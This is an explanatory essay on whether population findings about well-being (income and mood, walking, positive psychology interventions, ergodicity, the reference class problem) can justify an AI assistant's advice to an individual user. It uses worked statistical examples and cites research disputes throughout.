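# Can findings about well-being across a population tell an AI what will help a particular user?

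## What a finding about many people says, and what one person needs to know

Psychologists, economists and epidemiologists study well-being mostly by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, what mood they are in, and how often they feel anxious or low. They collect answers from thousands or even millions of people and look for factors associated with high and low scores. Their results nearly always describe populations. For example, people with higher incomes report slightly better moods on average, and the result of a typical trial is the number of points by which a programme raised the mean score.

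Someone who asks an AI assistant for advice wants to know what would help them in particular. For example, a 34-year-old woman who works from home and sleeps badly might ask whether she would be happier if she used less social media or took a walk every day. Researchers have published a great deal on both questions, and an assistant can summarise it in seconds, but she took part in none of those studies. Statisticians, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether the studies can justify an answer to her, and by what reasoning.

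Questions like hers are common. Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, drew a random sample of one million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. It then searched for people asking what they should do in their own lives, excluding requests for facts or general opinions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that roughly 6%, or some 38,000 conversations, fit this description. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The percentages are approximate because an automated classifier sorted the conversations, and Claude's users are not a representative sample of the public. Anthropic also had only the transcripts, so it could not see what people did next or whether the advice helped.

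### What the scores measure

"Happier" can mean several things, and researchers measure them separately. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, divides subjective well-being into three components in its guidelines for national statistics offices (OECD, 2025). Life evaluation is a person's considered judgement of their life. Surveys usually ask people how satisfied they are with their life on a scale from 0 to 10, and by 2023 close to 90% of OECD countries included a life satisfaction question in their national household surveys. Affect is what a person feels at a particular time. Memory distorts people's reports of it, so the best measures cover the past day or less. In experience sampling, a phone prompts people several times a day for days or weeks to report what they are doing and how they feel. The third component, eudaimonia, includes people's sense that their activities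 are worthwhile and that they are competent, autonomous and growing.

Clinical research relies more on symptom scales. A common depression questionnaire lists nine symptoms, such as poor sleep and loss of interest, and asks how often each has bothered the person over the past two weeks. The answers add up to a score from 0 to 27. A fall in that score means fewer or less frequent symptoms, which is not the same as having a good life.

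Different measures of well-being can give different results for the same person. A new parent may be tired and short-tempered most times a phone survey asks about their mood, and still rate their life at nine out of ten. All of these measures are also indirect. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that no instrument measures pleasure, so researchers have to rely on people's reports, and two people with the same experience may use the scale differently. They add that the easiest measures to collect are often the least closely related to well-being itself. Income, for example, is simple to record but a poor guide to how satisfied someone is.

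Most findings about these scores begin as correlations. To compute the correlation between walking and mood, for example, a researcher works out how many standard deviations each person is above or below the average on each measure, multiplies each person's two numbers, and takes the mean of the products. The result, written r, runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the points on a graph of mood against walking lie exactly on a rising line, and at 0 there is no straight-line trend. The calculation treats the two measures alike, so r would be the same whether walking lifts mood, good mood leads people to walk more, or neither affects the other.

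### Four steps from finding to advice

Suppose a survey shows that people who walk every day are happier. An assistant that tells a user to take a daily walk on that basis is making four inferences, and any of them can be wrong even if the others are right.

1. From association to cause. Daily walkers may be happier because of the walking. Or people with good health and free afternoons may both walk more and feel better.
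2. From the average to this person. Walking may raise mood on average and do nothing for her, or leave her worse off if she has a bad knee and lives beside a ring road.
3. From the study period to now. Researchers followed certain people for certain weeks. The benefit may fade once the walk is routine, and June is a poor guide to January.
4. From the measured score to what she cares about. The study may have recorded momentary mood when what she wants is to sleep through the night, or to be more patient with her children.

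Gabriel and colleagues worry most about the step from association to cause. They write that most well-being metrics rest on correlates, and that if an assistant recommends changes on that basis, the associations may break down once people act on them. They propose experiments, which fix that step but not the others.

Five views of how an assistant may use population findings differ over which step from finding to advice fails and how to repair it. The first is that the average effect is still the best guide available for a person about whom little else is known. Psychologists who follow single individuals over time object that findings about groups do not describe what happens within a person. Some statisticians would narrow the finding to people who resemble the user, while others would have the user try both options and keep a record. The fifth view is that the difficulty lies in the last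 step, because only the user's own values can determine what counts as help.

### What an effect on one person is

Statisticians have an exact definition of what the user wants to know. Let Y be her mood this evening on a scale from 0 to 100. Y(1) is her mood if she walks today, and Y(0) is her mood if she does not. These are her potential outcomes, and the individual treatment effect of the walk is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). If her mood would be 64 with the walk and 60 without it, the effect is +4.

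Nobody can observe that number, because by evening she has either walked or stayed in, and only one of the two moods has occurred. The review *Causal Inference* (2025) uses the statistician Paul Holland's name for this, the fundamental problem of causal inference, and treats it as a problem of missing data, since at least one of the two outcomes is missing for every person. Staying in tomorrow would not supply today's missing outcome, because tomorrow follows a different night's sleep and brings different work.

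Researchers can estimate the average treatment effect, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a population. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, explain why using an imagined trial in which a coin toss decides who spends the day being talkative, and the same reasoning applies to walking. The mean of the individual differences equals the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0). Random assignment makes the walkers and non-walkers alike in their potential outcomes, apart from chance, so the walkers' mean Y(1) estimates everyone's mean Y(1), and the non-walkers' mean Y(0) estimates everyone's mean Y(0). Each person's recorded mood is the potential outcome for the option that person took, so subtracting the non-walkers' mean mood from the walkers' estimates the average effect, even though no individual effect was observed.

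The average doesn't show how each person is affected. The invented figures below list one set of moods for four people without a walk, and two possible sets with a walk.

| Person | No walk | Walk, case A | Effect, case A | Walk, case B | Effect, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 52 | +2 | 58 | +8 |
| Ben | 60 | 62 | +2 | 64 | +4 |
| Chloe | 55 | 57 | +2 | 55 | 0 |
| Dev | 65 | 67 | +2 | 61 | −4 |
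| Mean | 57.5 | 59.5 | +2 | 59.5 | +2 |

A large trial among people like these would find a mean difference of about 2 points in either case. "Walking will help you a little" is true of everybody in case A but of nobody in case B, where two people gain more than a little, Chloe gains nothing and Dev would do better not to walk. Statisticians call this variation heterogeneity, and how much real effects vary is a factual question that the definition doesn't settle.

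The effect on one person can also change from one occasion to the next. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) separates the effect on a person on one occasion from that person's average over many occasions. A walk after a quarrel, for example, may affect a woman differently from a walk after a good night's sleep. The paper also points out that even the average effect can differ between two people with identical recorded characteristics, because unrecorded characteristics play a part. Collecting more data about a user may therefore not be enough to predict what will help them.

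The question itself is also somewhat vague. Rohrer and Murayama argue that talkativeness has many effects on happiness rather than one, depending on how long the person talks, what the alternative is and when someone measures the outcome. How the change comes about can also matter. They note that a diet, an exercise regime and an amputation all reduce body weight but have different consequences for survival. "Less social media" is vague in the same way, because if she replaces an hour of it with sleep, that is a different treatment from replacing it with television.

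### Comparing people and comparing days

A survey compares different people, while a user is asking how different versions of her own day would compare. These comparisons can give opposite results, as in the standard typing example from *Ecological fallacy* (Hamaker and Hoekstra, 2025). When a group of people each type for a minute, the faster typists make fewer errors. But when one of them types many times at different speeds, that person makes more errors when typing faster. Telling a clumsy typist to speed up because of the group result would therefore lead to more errors.

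Both results are correct. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, explain the difference by skill. Good typists are both quick and accurate, so skill produces the pattern across people. A single typist's skill hardly changes from one minute to the next, so it cannot produce that pattern within one person. A link found by comparing people is called a between-person association, and a link found by comparing one person's own moments or days is called a within-person association. They also differ for exercise. People who exercise more have a lower risk of heart attack, but a given person is more likely to have one during exercise than at rest.

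In *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) found such reversals in brain scans of more than 4,000 children and adolescents. During the scans, participants had to respond quickly to an arrow, or hold back if a stop signal appeared. In some brain networks, activity and reaction time were correlated in one direction across people and in the opposite direction across trials within a person. A finding at one level can be assumed to hold at the other only if the process is ergodic, meaning that its statistics are the same across people at one time as within any one person over time. Hamaker and Hoekstra think psychological processes are seldom ergodic. This limit applies even to simple percentages. If 40% of students report stress on a given day, it does not follow that each student is stressed for 40% of the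 day.

The assistant should not ignore surveys and look only at the user's own diary, because an association within one person is still only an association. Comparing a person with herself removes the influence of whatever stays constant about her, such as her childhood or temperament, provided that influence also stays constant. It does not remove the influence of things that change from day to day. In Rohrer and Murayama's example, people may be both more talkative and happier on days when they go to a party, and the party may account for the whole association. Similarly, the user may take her walks on sunny days, or on days when her last meeting ends at four, and either could explain why she feels better on those days.

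Time scale also matters. An evening walk could lift her mood every time without making her a happier person by next year. In *Experiments in Daily Life*, Neubauer, Koval and colleagues (2025) use mathematics and simulations to show that causal effects within a person do not always lead to differences between people. Other benefits may build up so slowly that a three-week diary misses them, and they might show only in a comparison between long-term walkers and everyone else. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that the evidence that smoking causes cancer came largely from comparing different people, though cancer develops inside individuals. Researchers had to work out what theory would explain the pattern, which took more work than reading off a correlation, but they did learn something about what goes on within a person from comparisons between people.

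### Income and happiness

In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey that asked US residents yes-or-no questions about how they had felt the day before. They found that emotional well-being rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then stopped rising. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used experience sampling and reached the opposite conclusion. About 33,000 employed Americans answered the question "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale, 1.7 million times in all, and their average mood kept rising with income well past $200,000. It rose in line with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain in mood.

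Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalyzed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023, *Income and emotional well-being*). They calculated the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of mood within each income band and traced how each rose with income. The slope for the median did not change significantly at $100,000. At the 15th percentile, it fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, which was not significantly different from zero. Near the top of the mood range, mood rose faster with income above $100,000. Kahneman and Deaton had seen a general plateau because their questions were too easy to answer positively. High earners averaged 89% of the maximum on the positive items, so the survey could identify unhappy people but could not distinguish degrees of happiness among the rest.

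This refinement seems likely to help an assistant. Suppose the same user earns $110,000, feels low most days, and asks whether to seek a promotion. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money may not relieve the miseries that remain above $100,000, such as bereavement or clinical depression. An assistant could easily conclude that it should advise her against seeking the promotion.

The correlation between average mood and log income was small, at 0.09. If both followed bell curves, the richer of two people picked at random would be the happier one about 53% of the time. Median mood was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 than at $15,000. Those incomes are about four doublings apart, so a 10% raise corresponds to roughly a sixth of a point, which is far smaller than the differences between people that have nothing to do with income.

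The analysis also leaves open whether higher income causes greater happiness. Each participant reported an income only once, so the analysis compares people who earn different amounts and doesn't track what happens when someone's income changes. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, object that the joint paper doesn't adjust for anything else that might affect both earnings and mood, such as good health. Killingsworth and colleagues say they are describing "cross-sectional associations", but they also write of suffering that diminishes as income increases. Rohrer and Wenz are right that a disclaimer does little when the paper's opening question is whether larger incomes make people happier.

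Their other objection is that "the least happy 15%" is a position in the mood ranking, held by different people at $80,000 and at $160,000, rather than a group that anyone followed as their incomes rose. To read the flat line as what happens to an unhappy person who earns more, one has to assume rank invariance, which means that someone near the bottom at one income would also be near the bottom at another. That is hard to believe. A man whose misery comes from debt might move far up the ranking after a raise, while a widow on the same salary stays where she is. The flat line is compatible with both outcomes, and the user could be in either position.

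The threshold is also in doubt. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the joint paper took the $100,000 figure from the earlier Gallup study instead of estimating it from the phone data. The joint paper then fitted separate lines on either side, which produced an unexplained jump in mood among the unhappiest right at the threshold. When Arslan let the curve take whatever shape fitted best, a bend was not clearly better than a straight line, and any flattening came only after $200,000, where there were few participants. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, also puts the plateau around $200,000. Arslan advises that nobody should refuse a raise, since the expected gain stays positive even for the unhappy. That is a sensible bet, but it relies on an average and assumes that the association reflects a cause.

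How a raise affects one person also depends on circumstances that a curve of mood against income leaves out. *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026) covered 109 countries and found that in 80% of them, well-being tracked people's rank in the national income distribution more closely than the amount they earned. If rank is what matters, a promotion that moves someone past her peers would do more for her than a pay rise that everyone gets. The promotion would also bring new hours and a new boss, and she would be living with it now, whereas the phone reports date from 2009 to 2015.

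Finally, the answer depends on which measure of well-being is used. Akkiraju and Rao (2025), in *Higher income is associated with greater life satisfaction, and more stress*, used Gallup responses from 2.05 million US adults between 2008 and 2017. Life satisfaction rose with household income. Stress became less common as income rose to about $63,000, and more common above that. At $110,000, the user is well above that point, where people who earn more tend to report both greater satisfaction and more stress. Even a perfect forecast of how the promotion would change each score would leave her to decide which one matters to her.

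## The view that the average is the best available guide to one person

However weak the income studies are, the woman who was offered a promotion still has to accept it or turn it down. An assistant that sets averages aside will usually have to advise her based on its own impression of her from what she has typed. People who defend the average point out that such impressions have a poor record.

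Psychologists built up that record by comparing two ways of forecasting what someone will do. A clinician reads the file, perhaps interviews the person, and forms a judgement. A statistical method applies a fixed rule, such as an equation, to recorded facts. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, write that the statistical method did at least as well in every one. In a 1943 study, for example, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after interviewing each student and reading test scores, personality and interest inventories and an eight-page form. An equation using only an aptitude score and high school grades was about as accurate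 for women and more accurate for men.

Grove later collected 136 such studies. Although clinicians had extra information in most of them, the statistical method was clearly more accurate in 64, about equally accurate in 64, and less accurate in 8. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues put the statistical method's average advantage at about 10%.

People sometimes claim more from these results than they support. The equation for grades used each student's own scores, so it gave different students different predictions. Its success is a reason to use personal facts systematically rather than ignore them. The studies also concerned events that researchers could later check, such as grades or parole violations. Nobody can similarly check an individual treatment effect, such as what a walk did for one person.

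Meehl also allowed an exception, now known as the broken leg. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, because he nearly always goes on this day of the week. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should overrule the formula, because the injury is certain, its consequence is obvious, and it is too rare for any formula to include. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who may overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and lose more accuracy on the false ones than they gain on the real ones. An assistant could easily do the same, because users mention many possible exceptions in a long conversation. A stress fracture is a good reason not to recommend a daily walk, but "I'm not really a walking person" may not be.

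Clinicians often objected that group statistics do not apply to individuals, since every person is unique. Grove and Meehl answered that a patient who asks how often an operation works and how many people die of it would rightly be annoyed if her doctor said percentages are irrelevant because she is unique. Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued that if you have to play Russian roulette, the choice between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five matters a great deal, even if you only play once.

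A more technical version of the objection is that a percentage can be precise for a group but hugely uncertain for one member of it. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) discusses critics of violence risk scores who illustrated this with a card game that a player wins 75% of the time. They calculated a margin of error from 12% to 99% for a single deal. Dawid calls the calculation misconceived. The player will either win or lose, and "75%" already describes how uncertain that is.

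### The expected gain for one user

Suppose a good trial finds that a daily walk raises life satisfaction by an average of 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the assistant knows nothing about the user that distinguishes her from the participants. The walk could then affect her as it affected any one of them. The expected effect on her is the sum of each possible effect multiplied by its probability, which is the trial's average of 0.2 points.

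The argument assumes only what statisticians call exchangeability, which means that, given what you know, swapping people would not change your forecasts. People don't have to be alike to be exchangeable in this sense. Dawid gives the example of a class that includes both brilliant and struggling students. Someone who doesn't know which are which can still treat them as exchangeable.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, turn this into a rule for doctors. A doctor should treat a patient if, given everything the doctor knows about them, the chance of recovery is higher with treatment than without it. The difference between the two chances is the conditional average treatment effect, which is the average effect among people who share the patient's known characteristics. Over many patients, no other rule that uses the same information produces more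 recoveries. This matters for an assistant because it advises so many people. If a million exchangeable users took up the walk, they would gain about 200,000 points in total, however unevenly the gains were spread.

Guessing at missing facts does not improve the rule. Suppose the effect of walking depends on whether someone is an introvert, and the user hasn't said whether they are. If the assistant weights the expected effects for introverts and extraverts by how common each group is, it just gets the overall average again.

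Her chance of being worse off depends on how much the effect varies between people, as well as on the average. The table compares a small spread with a large one, assuming that individual effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.2 points.

| | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| People who benefit | 98% | 69% |
| People who end up worse off | 2% | 31% |
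| Average loss among those worse off | 0.04 | 0.26 |

In the first case, zero is two standard deviations below the mean, so hardly anyone falls below it. In the second, zero is only half a standard deviation below the mean, so nearly a third of people do.

If the user wants the highest expected life satisfaction, the advice is the same in both cases. A drawback does not change this by itself. For example, if the walk takes up time worth 0.15 points to her, the expected net gain is 0.05 either way.

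When people can stop, variation in effects becomes an advantage. Suppose everyone tries walking for a month, finds out exactly how much it helps, and continues only if it does. Across all users, including those who stop, the later gain averages 0.28 points when effects vary widely and 0.20 when they hardly vary. A trial month could make sense even for a habit whose average benefit doesn't justify the time it takes. If the time were worth 0.25 points, walking permanently would leave people 0.05 points worse off on average. But if only those whose benefit exceeded 0.25 points continued, the later net gain across all users would average 0.14 points with the larger spread. In practice, she may not learn nearly so much from a month, which is a difficulty for the view that users should test their own responses. She also can't try out having a child for a month, and a 31% chance of being worse off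 is a serious consideration in a decision like that.

She may also dislike a loss more than she values an equal gain. With the larger spread, gains average 0.28 points across all users and losses average 0.08. Ignoring the time it takes, taking up walking permanently is still worthwhile unless she counts a lost point about three and a half times as heavily as a gained one. With the smaller spread, she would have to count it more than 200 times as heavily. As with Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, an ordinary trial does not show which spread is correct.

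The argument also assumes that the user resembles the people in the trial. Dawid and Senn call this highly implausible, since trials select their participants in ways that make them untypical. They think the direction of the effect may still carry over even when its exact size does not. They describe a drug study in which volunteers took two versions of a drug, each more than once. The researchers could estimate how each volunteer's body absorbed one version relative to the other, but they found no evidence that this ratio really differed between people. The average was therefore a better guide to each volunteer than that volunteer's own noisy result. This is a favourable case for the average, since moods may well vary more than drug absorption.

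### Which group's average?

Exchangeability seldom lasts beyond the start of a conversation. Once the user says she is 34, works from home and sleeps badly, she belongs to several smaller groups, and the average effect may differ in each. Philosophers call the resulting difficulty the reference class problem. The English logician John Venn described it in the nineteenth century in *The Logic of Chance*. In his example, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with consumption. Both statistics apply to John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, but they lead to opposite advice.

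The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class "for which suitable statistics can be compiled", a rule that *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* quotes and examines. The rule does not help John Smith if nobody has studied consumptive Englishmen, because Englishmen and consumptives overlap and neither class contains the other. Narrow classes also give unreliable averages. Suppose life satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. A trial of 4,000 people, half of them walking, would estimate the average effect to within about 0.12 points. If only 40 participants resembled the user, the margin for that group would be about 1.2 points, six times the effect of 0.2 points.

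In practice, the choice of reference class makes a large difference. Stern (2010) points out in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* that valid methods of predicting medical risk can give the same patient very different figures because they use different risk factors. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that no interpretation of probability avoids this problem, and that we should treat probabilities as conditional from the start. On his account, "her chance of benefiting" is incomplete unless we say what it is conditional on.

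Dawid shows that even complete records may not determine which reference class to use. Suppose you want to estimate the chance that a student called Karl will fail statistics. You could use how often Karl fails his other exams, or how often other students fail statistics. Both are reasonable, and they will usually differ. An assistant estimating whether a user will take to walking has the same choice between how the user took to other new habits and how other people took to walking.

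Dawid concludes that individual risk has no unassailable definition, but he thinks a forecaster can still use what is known about a person to give a probability, and be judged on the results. For instance, it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. He also thinks it can be sensible to deliberately use only a few characteristics, because forecasts based on very detailed information are harder to get right. This is good advice for an assistant, but checking forecasts against results covers only part of what an assistant needs to know. It could show whether 60% of users who were told they had a 60% chance of feeling better did feel better, but not how many of them would have felt better anyway.

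So the reference class problem means that an assistant has to choose which average to use and should be able to explain its choice. The problem doesn't show that averages are useless for advising one person.

### Does it matter who would have been harmed?

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, thinks an average effect can leave out what a patient most needs to know. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing to anyone, or it may save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%. They argue that a patient would see a difference between these two possibilities, though they accept that a policy maker might not.

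Mueller and Pearl also show that researchers can sometimes find out which story is true by combining a trial with a survey of people who chose for themselves. In their main example, also invented, 49% of men in a trial survive with a drug and 21% survive without it. In the survey, 70% of men choose the drug, and the survival rate is 70% both for those who take it and for those who don't. Mueller and Pearl assume that the trial and the survey cover the same population and that the drug works identically in both.

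1. Men who avoid the drug and survive make up 21% of all men (0.3 × 0.7). That accounts for everyone who survives without the drug in the trial, so the men who would choose it must all die without it.
2. Men who choose the drug and survive make up 49% of all men (0.7 × 0.7). That accounts for everyone who survives with the drug in the trial, so the men who would avoid it must all die if they take it.
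3. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%.

Women have the same trial results as men, but the women's survey results imply that the drug saves 28% of women and kills none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take it without hesitation, while a man has a difficult decision.

Dawid and Senn would give the drug to both. Among men, 49% survive if all take it and 21% survive if none do. A doctor who treats only when the chance of benefit is more than three times the chance of harm would need a chance of benefit above 63% to treat men. The doctor would therefore withhold the drug, and 28 more men in every hundred would die. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical. They also doubt that there is any fact about what would have happened to a particular patient under the other treatment, unless the world is fully deterministic. And they think trials and surveys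 almost never cover populations similar enough for the calculation to work. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) make the ethical point more generally in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, arguing that when the outcome is death, policies based on individual benefit and harm will usually let more people die.

Both sides could do better than either policy by asking each man what he would choose. The drug never harms men who would choose it and never helps men who would avoid it. If each followed his own inclination, 70% would survive. Finding a characteristic that separates those who benefit from those who don't is more useful than knowing how many of each there are. In their 2024 rejoinder to Mueller and Pearl, Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, given the same survey data, an analysis without counterfactuals will always lead to the same conclusion as one with them about whether a treatment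 does harm.

For someone who cares only about what happens to them, Dawid and Senn seem to be right. In the first example, a patient has a 10% chance of dying with or without the drug, whichever story is true. Mueller and Pearl's numbers matter to someone who thinks that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, but it is disputed whether that preference is coherent. In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) consider a choice between two guns, one that kills with probability 1/6 and one with probability 1/7. If the two outcomes are independent, then in 6 cases out of 42 the safer gun spares you when the other would have killed you, and in 5 it kills you when the other would have spared you. Someone who gives each life saved by the safer gun half the weight of each death it causes would compare 3 with 5 and choose the more dangerous gun.

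That is absurd for guns, but *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) applies the same numbers to a judge deciding whether to impose cash bail. Bail would prevent a new arrest for 14% of defendants and cause one for 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could reasonably choose not to impose bail. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if the axioms apply to what would have happened as well as to what did.

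An assistant might have a similar reason for caution, since a user may blame it more for a bad suggestion than for one it never made. It would not need to know the exact risk of harm, because an upper limit can be enough, as Watson and Beckers (2026) show in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*. In their example, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it. If a rule requires the chance of benefit to be more than three times the chance of harm, it allows treatment when the chance of harm is below 14%. The trial alone shows only that this chance is at most 21%. Adding survey data lowers the limit to 16%, which is still too high. Assuming also that treatment never lowers anybody's probability of recovery reduces the limit to 11.5%, so the rule allows treatment.

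This is less useful for advice about happiness, because the average effects are much smaller. Suppose 55% of people who take up walking feel better after a month, compared with 50% of those who don't. The chance that walking prevents a given person from feeling better could be anywhere from 0 to 45%. The same rule would require that chance to be below 2.5%, and a cautious assistant would rarely have enough evidence to show that it is.

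### How good the available averages are

The case for relying on the average also depends on how reliable that average is. The best-studied happiness exercises come from positive psychology, which tries to increase positive feelings and behaviour instead of treating symptoms. Typical exercises include writing a thank-you letter and listing three good things that happened today. Researchers report the results as effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between the average scores of the group that did the exercise and a comparison group, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

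An early review in 2009 put the effect of positive psychology interventions on well-being at 0.61. Bolier, Haverman and colleagues (2013), in *Positive psychology interventions*, included only randomised studies, 39 of them with 6,139 participants. They found effects of 0.34 on subjective well-being, 0.20 on psychological well-being, which includes purpose and mastery, and 0.23 on depression. Even these estimates may be too high, because Bolier and colleagues rated 20 of the studies as low quality and only one as high, and saw signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

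Newer reviews also report modest effects. *Positive changes in daily life?* (Tomczyk and Ewert, 2025) cites a review of 347 studies that found small to moderate effects, and a reanalysis of earlier reviews that found smaller effects after allowing for differences in the studies' methods. The paper's own review covered 16 studies of exercises done through phone apps or diaries. Across six studies, the effect on positive mood was 0.29 straight after the programme. Across five studies, the effect on well-being at follow-up was 0.21 and was not statistically significant. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, an effect size of 0.2 is a gain of 0.4 points out of 10. Someone picked at random from the exercise group would score higher than someone picked from the comparison group about 56% of the time.

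Larger figures often come from studies without a control group. Blodgett, Birch and colleagues (2022), in *What Works to Improve Wellbeing?*, reviewed 223 British programmes, but only 36% of the studies had a control group. Programmes on resilience and self-management showed the largest improvement, 0.72 standard deviations from before to after. But none of the studies of these programmes that had a control group found that participants improved more than the controls. People tend to join such programmes when they feel low, and many would have recovered anyway. An assistant that quoted the 0.72 as the benefit of joining would therefore mislead the user.

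In a 2023 review, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn identified the five happiness strategies that media articles recommend most: gratitude, being more sociable, exercise, mindfulness and spending time in nature. They then searched for experiments on these strategies that met modern standards. They found reasonably good evidence that gratitude and sociability lift mood at least briefly, but little good evidence that the other three make people in the general population happier. A daily walk combines two of those three, exercise and time in nature. Walking may still help, and it has other health benefits, but the 0.2 points in the worked example are not an established figure.

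Folk and Dunn's 2024 review, *How Can People Become Happier?*, covered a wider range of strategies and used only experiments whose researchers had registered their analysis plans in advance. They again found that being more sociable may reliably make people happier, but found surprisingly little support for many popular recommendations, including random acts of kindness. An assistant that relied on averages would therefore have better reason to suggest that the woman who works from home see more people than to recommend the daily walk she asked about.

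## The view that findings about groups do not describe what happens within a person

The advice to see more people rests on experiments, but most findings about well-being come from surveys in which researchers question many people once and compare their answers. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar published a manifesto arguing that such results generally do not apply to the individuals who gave the answers, and that a branch of mathematics developed for physics explains why. Borsboom and Haslbeck credit the manifesto with a sharp increase in studies that measure the same people repeatedly.

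Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, asks whether analysing many people's answers on one occasion would give the same results as analysing one person's answers to the same questions on many occasions. If the results differ, epidemiologists and sociologists could still use survey results to study populations, but psychologists could not use them to explain how an individual functions.

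### Two conditions for moving between levels

Physicists faced a similar question about gases. They can average a quantity such as speed across all the particles at one instant, or for one particle over a long time. In 1931 and 1932, the mathematicians George Birkhoff and John von Neumann proved theorems about when these two averages agree. Physicists call a process ergodic when they do. According to *When Average Isn't Good Enough*, Molenaar was apparently the first to connect these theorems with research on people.

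Suppose a spreadsheet records minutes of physical activity, with a row for each of 100 people and a column for each of 100 days. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* explains that if activity were ergodic, the mean and standard deviation of any row would match those of any column. Apart from chance differences, everybody would have to be equally active in the long run, and the group's average activity would have to be the same every day.

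For scores that follow a bell curve, Molenaar gives two conditions for group findings to apply within a person. The first is homogeneity, which means that every person follows exactly the same dynamic model, the rules by which someone's state today depends on their earlier states. The second is stationarity, which means that a person's average stays constant, their scores have no cycles, and the link between two scores depends only on how far apart in time they are.

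Molenaar concludes that learning, development, habituation and adaptation are almost never stationary, because they all involve growth or decline. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) gives the example of students learning calculus, who may become less frustrated as they improve. Someone who takes up a daily walk may change in a similar way. Even a mood that dips every Monday is not stationary, because a stationary process has no cycles. Hamaker and Schuurman add that a process can be roughly stationary for a while, so a researcher might reasonably treat a person's mood as stable over one month but not over twenty years.

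Homogeneity fails when people respond to the same thing in different ways. Hamaker and Schuurman describe children who reported their effort, performance and sense of control for each task in class. For most of them, more effort led to better performance and then to a stronger sense of control. Some children then worked harder, while others relaxed. A teacher who tried to motivate the whole class by giving pupils a sense of control would get more effort from some and less from others.

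### How a survey correlation mixes two others

When people's personal averages differ, a group finding can mislead about individuals even if everyone responds in the same way. In another of Hamaker and Schuurman's examples, a researcher finds in a diary study that each participant's anxiety falls by the same amount after an alcoholic drink. The researcher then surveys a large sample on a single evening and finds that people who drank more are more anxious. The results differ because participants vary greatly in their usual drinking and anxiety, and those who usually drink more also tend to be more anxious.

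A short calculation explains the survey result. The number of drinks someone has this evening is their usual number plus this evening's departure from it, and their anxiety can be split the same way. The covariance of two measures is the average product of their distances from their means. If the departures are unrelated to the usual levels, the covariance of drinks and anxiety is the covariance of the usual levels plus the covariance of the departures.

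Now rescale both measures so that each has a total variance of 1, which makes their covariance equal to their correlation. Let s be the share of the variance that lies between people, and suppose it is the same for both measures. The usual levels then have a standard deviation of √s each, so their covariance is √s × √s times the between-person correlation, or s times that correlation. By the same reasoning, the departures contribute (1 − s) times the within-person correlation. The correlation in a one-evening survey is therefore:

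r = s × r(between) + (1 − s) × r(within)

Suppose 60% of the variance lies between people, the between-person correlation is +0.5 and the within-person correlation is −0.3. The survey correlation is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−0.3), which is 0.30 − 0.12, or +0.18. An assistant that took +0.18 as a description of one person would expect more anxiety on evenings with more drinks, when the opposite is true of everyone in the sample. With these two correlations, the survey has the wrong sign whenever more than 37.5% of the variance lies between people. (The −0.3 would be no reason to drink, since a calmer evening is compatible with growing anxiety over the years.)

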